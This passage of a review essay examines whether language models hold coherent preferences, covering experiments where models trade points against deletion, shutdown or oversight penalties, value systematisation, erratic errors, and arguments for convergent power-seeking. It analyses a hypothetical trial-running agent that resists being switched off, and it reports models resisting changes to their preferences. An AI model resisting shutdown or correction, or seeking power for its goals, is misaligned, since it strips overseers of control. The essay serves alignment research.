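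A second experiment measured preferences separately, by having the models rate 100 leisure activities. In new conversations, the models were then asked to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. With access to a clock, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often checked the time before deciding which digits stood for which activity. With a coin-tossing tool, it fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias when they reasoned at length. The models may have been choosing what they thought best for the friends, since their ratings of what would be good for the user were similar to their own preferences.

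Betley and colleagues also found an effect on persistence in a small exploratory experiment. They told models to send money to recipients using a tool that always failed, and counted how often the models tried before giving up. Models tended to try more times for recipients with higher ratings, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models do not try harder for outcomes they prefer. However, a failed payment presents a simple choice between trying again and stopping, while a writer who wants a prize must make many small improvements, none of which obviously secures it. Preferences may therefore matter more when one easy step brings about the preferred result. The models also differ, since Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the most capable ones. Running both experiments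 on the same models would help separate these explanations.

### Points against penalties

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had language models play a game. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty. The penalties included deletion, shutdown, less computing power and more human oversight, each with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time.

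A model that weighs points against penalties should choose 3 points while the penalty is mild and switch to 2 once avoiding the penalty is worth more than the extra point. The severity at which it switches measures this trade-off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk of deletion up to a severity of 4 and avoided it from 5 upwards. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point to avoid any risk of deletion, but always took the point when the penalty was more oversight or less computing power.

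Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models on six versions of the game. Of the 48 combinations, they classed five as showing coherent trade-offs, 17 as showing weak ones and 26 as showing none. They concluded that current AI systems lack unified preferences.

Their classification is too strict to support this. Most of the 26 cases involved little change in behaviour, and a model that always takes the extra point is consistent if it gives the penalty no weight. It may also be following instructions, because the prompt said that its goal was to get the most points. To count as coherent, a model's choices also had to move in one direction at every step. Suppose a model's true rate of choosing 3 fell steadily from 100% to 0 as the severity rose. With 50 answers at each level, chance would produce at least one step in the wrong direction more than half the time, and the model would then count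 as having only a weak trade-off. The game does show that models respond very differently to different penalties, and that for many of them a threat to themselves rarely overrides an instruction.

### From decisions back to preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from what people do. A forced choice between imaginary outcomes resembles a revealed preference but has no consequences, so it may be closer to a stated preference. Observers could instead fit utilities to the kind of decision they want to predict.

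Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, do this for decisions under uncertainty. They ask a language model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then look for the costs that best explain its decisions given those probabilities. For example, suppose a model advises doctors on whether to treat a suspected infection. If it recommends treatment whenever it puts the chance of infection above *p*, it acts as if

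cost of a missed infection / cost of needless treatment = (1 − *p*) / *p*

A treatment threshold of 10% implies that missing an infection is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. If the model's stated ratio is only four to one, its threshold should be 20%, so its decisions do not follow from its stated values. If it recommends treatment for one patient with an 8% probability of infection but not for a similar patient with a 15% probability, no fixed weighting of the two errors explains both decisions. Because this method measures beliefs separately from preferences, an observer is less likely to mistake an odd belief for an odd preference, as she might with Levine's pizza drone.

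The same comparison is possible in games with other players. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much weight models give to their partner's payoff and to the environment, first from standard one-off questions and then from their moves in strategic games. Both weights were higher when estimated from the questions. This difference can change predictions. For example, if a model's answers imply that it values a dollar for its partner at 50 cents, but its moves imply 10 cents, then only the estimate from its answers predicts that it will give up 30 cents to earn its partner a dollar. Models gave little weight to inequality in either setting, so some preferences did carry over.

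### The reach of a fitted utility

A utility function fitted to comparisons predicts best when a new task is a comparison in another form, such as recommending a charity. It can also help predict refusals and which way a model will lean when several answers seem acceptable. It has so far been nearly useless for predicting how well a model will write, translate or answer questions that have right answers. Performance on these tasks depends far more on what the user asks for than on what is at stake.

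Ackerman concludes that troubling preferences found in paired choices are probably not a safety concern. The writing experiment supports this conclusion for one risk, that a model will secretly do worse work for people it ranks low. It gives less reassurance about a model that recommends which hospital should receive a grant. That task calls for a judgement with many defensible answers, so a ranking of nationalities could influence the recommendation without making it look any less competent.

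## Whether greater capability makes agents more unified

Most arguments about expected-utility maximisation concern future AI far more capable than the language models in these experiments. An agent is unified to the extent that its choices follow the same ranking in every context. If agents become more unified as they become more capable, a single utility function may describe future AI well even if it describes current language models badly.

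### How narrow values might merge

Selection pushes agents towards unity, because developers and competitors tend to remove patterns of choice that lose money, like those in the money-pump arguments, at least where the losses are large enough to notice. Reflection also pushes agents towards unity. Suppose a coding assistant wants both to keep a program simple and to add every feature that users request. If it adds features on Monday and deletes them on Tuesday, it has a reason to decide once how to trade off the two aims.

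*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a process that could unify an agent's values further. In value systematisation, an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians are Ngo's clearest human example. Someone who starts with ordinary concerns about honesty, fairness and suffering may come to care mainly about total welfare, and may then lie whenever a lie increases it.

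Training might make an AI curious, eager for more tools and inclined to stockpile resources. The AI could then systematise these values into one broader goal of gaining power over the world. But an AI that values obedience and human morality might systematise them into the goal of doing what people would want under ideal conditions, so the process isn't always harmful.

Ngo thinks the outcome depends on a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means keeping one's existing values. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and developers strengthen this tendency because it helps an AI apply its skills to new tasks. But training also changes a network in small steps, which favours conservatism. The degree of systematising can vary by domain, as people systematise their moral views much more than their tastes in food. He expects early human-level AI to systematise less than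 people do, because large networks have more capacity and more data than brains, and so less need to simplify.

Values can also become narrower, which he calls value concretisation. An AI that values resources in general may end up valuing only money after further training where money is the only resource.

A commenter disputed that an agent would have any reason to replace its values. If it cares about X, Y and Z, and discovers that W roughly summarises them, it can use W as a shortcut and still care about X, Y and Z. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob may work to strengthen the national economy for their sake without coming to love the economy. Ngo replied that values are often too vague to settle hard cases, and that a broader value supplies a way to decide them. For example, many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley on to one person, but would not push that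 person in front of it, and they have no clear procedure for deciding such cases.

This gives an agent a reason to fill the gaps in its values, but it could do so without a single broad value. Another commenter suggested that it could add exceptions to its rules, as chess experts do when they refine their rules of thumb. Ten rules can conflict in 45 pairs, so an agent might need 45 exceptions, whereas a common scale would need only ten weights. The scale is therefore simpler, but only if the same weights work in every situation. If honesty should matter more than kindness in a medical report but less at a funeral, any fixed pair of weights will get one of these cases wrong.

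### Why values might stay separate

In the essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, DragonGod argues that intelligent systems will not come to maximise a single fixed utility function. The essay's main evidence is that natural selection favoured whatever helped animals to leave descendants, yet mammals came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. DragonGod thinks training will likewise produce many context-dependent values, as shard theory holds, but calls this low-confidence speculation.

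The argument depends on training resembling evolution in the relevant way. They differ in one respect, because developers can describe a goal to a language model in words it can use, while animals never received a description of what would help their genes spread. The breadth of the training also matters. One commenter pointed out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go, doesn't get distracted from winning.

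Other commenters disagreed about what agents with many values would do next. One expected them to resolve the conflicts they noticed but not to become global maximisers, because that would mean giving up things they cared about. Another replied that they could leave themselves unchanged and still build a separate AI that maximises one function. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design such a system, since capable AI comes from training. The second commenter thought that a designer could always put a trained mind inside a loop that scores plans and picks the best. That is possible in principle, but if a trained network does the scoring and its standards shift with context, the loop will not pursue one fixed goal.

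In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the philosopher and systems theorist Heylighen (2026) argues that the real world is too complicated for a single utility function. A language model that writes a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, far too many to score. Living things avoid this problem because natural selection has given them many quick, specialised responses, such as spitting out bitter berries, which are often poisonous. These responses belong to different contexts and often conflict. Heylighen considers the conflicts useful because they stop an animal from pursuing any one aim to an extreme.

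But an agent with too many options to examine can still serve a single goal, even though it cannot maximise exactly. No chess program can examine every possible game, yet a strong program's moves all serve the goal of winning.

Greater capability gives an agent more computing power to reconcile its partial models, but it also allows the agent to take on more kinds of work, which may require more models. Going from ten models to a hundred increases the number of pairs that could conflict from 45 to 4,950, though the two models in most pairs may never matter to the same decision.

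### Searching for something unknown

*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* gives a different reason to doubt that agents will become more unified as they become more capable. A superintelligent AI would have to make discoveries, and the essay argues that an agent can't rank its options coherently when it doesn't know what it will find. Its example is a scientist deciding whether to search for alien life. The search might lead to an invasion, peaceful contact or just a Nobel Prize, and she has no basis for assigning probabilities to these outcomes. She searches anyway because she values discovery, and she loses nothing by her own standards.

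We can test the premise about probabilities by giving her more choices. Suppose an invasion has a utility of −100, peaceful contact 100, the prize alone 10 and not searching 0. If she will give up one unit of utility for a shield that would prevent all harm from an invasion, she acts as if she thinks an invasion is at least 1% likely. If her choices about shields, insurance and telescope time are all consistent with each other, she acts as if she had probabilities after all.

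They may not fit together. Suppose she can say only that the prize alone is 90% likely, and that the other 10% is divided in some unknown way between invasion and contact. The expected utility of searching could then be anything from −1 to 19. The utility of not searching falls inside that range, so she has no settled preference, which is a preferential gap rather than a contradiction. A utility function could also explain her decision to search by giving some utility to the search itself. The essay's reply to this kind of objection, in a footnote, is that it depends on how we divide up her options.

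Discovery is a more lasting problem for an observer, who has to list the outcomes in advance but can't list a form of life that nobody has imagined. She could instead say that the scientist values whatever is new and understandable. That goal might stay the same through any number of discoveries, but it wouldn't help her much in predicting what the scientist will do after the next one.

### Different trends in language models

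Studies of language models appear to disagree about whether unity grows with capability. Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function better predicted the choices of models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The error on lotteries fell as MMLU scores rose (correlation −0.87).

Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern with their seven-step ladders. The table gives their results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4. A coherent model's choice rate should never fall as the steps improve.

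| | Curves that never dip, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves that clearly rise, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (Nano) | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Middle (Mini) | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Largest | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent.

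Reasoning raised the share of curves without a dip by 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family. The share rose by only 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and it fell by 9 for GLM-4.5. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning also reduced the share of curves that clearly rose. A flat curve has no dip, so part of the gain may come from models responding less to the differences between steps. The gain also varied by subject. For the middle-sized model, reasoning raised the share without a dip from 58% to 86% on global politics but only from 29% to 36% on personal freedom.

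In the writing-task experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, which model was most stable depended on the measure. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the lowest share of comparisons in which an outcome's rank differed significantly between two contexts, at 12.0%, against 33.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the larger Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest average change in rank, at 1.5 places, compared with 2.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6 for Claude.

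Noise could explain how similar changes produced such different percentages. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 12 of 20 answers in one context and in 8 of 20 in another. Its majority answer has reversed, but chance could easily have caused this. If another model's count goes from 19 to 1, chance is not a plausible explanation. Claude's changes may therefore have been easier to detect rather than larger. The ratios between utilities did vary more for Claude, typically by a factor of 3.7, compared with 1.7 for the small Llama, although those ratios depend on the zero point.

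These results are compatible because they concern different properties. A model could give very consistent answers to one short question, and so be easy to fit with a utility function, while ranking some outcomes differently in a Reddit post. It could also rank very different outcomes consistently but respond unreliably to small improvements in one of them. Greater capability might make a model both more consistent within each context and more sensitive to the differences between contexts.

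The correlation of 0.76 is also weak evidence about future AI. Many of the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested were small enough to have trouble understanding the questions, and a model that misreads a question will appear to have no stable ranking. Once a model understands the questions, further gains in capability may not have the same effect.

### Erratic and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether AI fails in the same way each time or in different ways. They gave language models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

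error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose a coding model's work has to pass two tests. If it always passes the first and always fails the second, its error is entirely bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. If it instead passes each test half the time, it fails just as many tests overall, but its error-incoherence is 50%. If it improves until it passes each test 90% of the time, its error-incoherence rises to 90%, because its few failures are unpredictable. A model that does very good work can therefore have high error-incoherence.

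The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors became. This was partly because harder tasks take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, the longer ones were still more erratic, although they succeeded about as often.

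This seems to conflict with the benefit of reasoning for GPT-5.4. However, a model may reason at length on a particular attempt because it has become confused. When the researchers allowed models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging three independent answers cuts the variance to 0.1 and error-incoherence to 50%. An agent that sends payments or deletes files usually can't average those actions.

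In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models made less erratic errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were equally or more erratic, though the data were noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

That conclusion goes beyond the measurements, because erratic errors don't show that an agent lacks a stable goal. A beginner at chess wants to win every game but blunders differently each time. Similarly, in one of the study's own experiments, researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so erratic errors made up a larger share of those that remained. The larger networks had learned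 the target better but could not yet reach it reliably. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may have a false belief, not a wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing. In those cases, they expect greater capability to remove the other errors and leave the model consistently pursuing the wrong objective. Their own tasks had clear correct answers, so training rewarded roughly what people wanted. The models date from 2025, so the results also leave open whether the trend continues in newer agents that work on much longer tasks.

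### One intelligence or many

All these comparisons assume that we can rank language models by capability. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disagreements about AI to that assumption. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that different systems have to different degrees. One well-known realist measure is a weighted sum of how well an agent does in every possible environment:

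Υ(π) = *w*₁*V*₁(π) + *w*₂*V*₂(π) + …

Here π is the agent, *V*₁(π) is its expected success in the first environment, and *w*₁ is the weight given to that environment. Pluralists think intelligence consists of many capacities, each suited to particular surroundings. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have walked. This works well in a desert but would fail in a forest full of obstacles, where animals do better with landmarks. A realist can reply that both methods are approximate solutions to the same problem of finding a path. A pluralist will say that the common problem exists only in the observer's description.

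According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to expect superintelligent agents with coherent goals, while pluralists expect different dangers in different areas of use. Neither expectation follows from the view of intelligence alone. A single general problem-solving ability could serve whichever goal the current context activates, and a collection of specialised skills could serve one goal, as a firm's departments can all work to increase its profits. The realist view makes it reasonable to expect competence to carry over from one area to another, but showing that goals will also carry over takes a separate argument.

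### Which agents would seek power

Omohundro and later writers argued that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will seek them. The most sweeping version of this argument requires the agent to have one utility function that compares results across contexts and covers the whole future. More resources nearly always let such an agent increase its expected utility a little further, so it never has enough, and it has the same interest in power whether a user asks it to book a hotel or run a factory.

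A more modest version requires only a goal that lasts. Suppose an AI agent is running a year-long drug trial and has no settled preferences about anything else. The trial has a 90% chance of success if the agent keeps running and a 40% chance if someone switches the agent off. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to secure the money and computing power the trial needs. It has reason to seek power only where that helps the trial, and only until the trial ends, but a year may be long enough to do serious harm.

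An agent with conflicting goals can also seek power. Suppose one part of an agent wants to build hospitals and another wants to build parks, and they share its budget equally. If the budget rises from $10 million to $20 million, each part gets $10 million instead of $5 million, so both favour the increase. The agent would therefore support it even if it acted only when both parts agreed. One part might oppose the increase, however, if it expected the other to take the whole of the larger budget.

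Other values that conflict with seeking power may hold such agents back. Suppose success in the drug trial is worth 10 units of utility to the agent. Being switched off would lower its expected utility by (0.9 − 0.4) × 10 = 5 units. If it also values obeying the staff, and resisting them would lower it by 8, the agent will let them switch it off. Ngo similarly expects AI to behave acceptably at first, because trying to seize control would conflict with many of its values. He worries that systematisation could turn some of those values into means to other goals. If the agent came to value obedience only because it usually helps the trial, it would no longer lose those 8 units by resisting when disobedience helped more.

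Heylighen rejects the idea that AI will converge on seeking power. He argues that living things want to survive because natural selection eliminated those that didn't, whereas language models get their goals from users' requests and have no such drive. He adds that an agent could never list every possible obstacle to its goal, let alone remove them all. These are good objections to a machine with one rigid goal that plans for every contingency, but they have less force against the drug-trial agent, whose goal comes from a user's request. That agent can try to keep running without an inborn wish to survive, as long as it predicts that the trial will probably fail without it, and it has to deal only with the obstacle it currently faces. Heylighen also emphasises that people have many conflicting values, but some people still seek power.

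Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' answers to imaginary choices, then compared those utilities with how much power each outcome would give the model. Larger models more strongly disliked outcomes that gave them power to coerce others, and showed little interest in other kinds of power. But they were also more favourable to outcomes in which they or their values would spread, and less willing to accept large changes to their preferences. Answers to imaginary choices have so far been a poor guide to how hard a model will work for the outcomes it ranks highly.

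Developers would look for trouble in different places depending on which description is right. If an advanced AI has one global utility function, it pursues the same goal in all its work, and it may behave well in small tasks only because they offer nothing worth seizing. If its preferences depend on context, developers can't infer much about how it will run a drug trial from how well it behaves when booking hotels, so they have to test it on long tasks where it could gain by resisting control. Tests could still miss a change that comes later. Ngo suggests that an AI might not systematise its values until it meets a new kind of situation, like a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.
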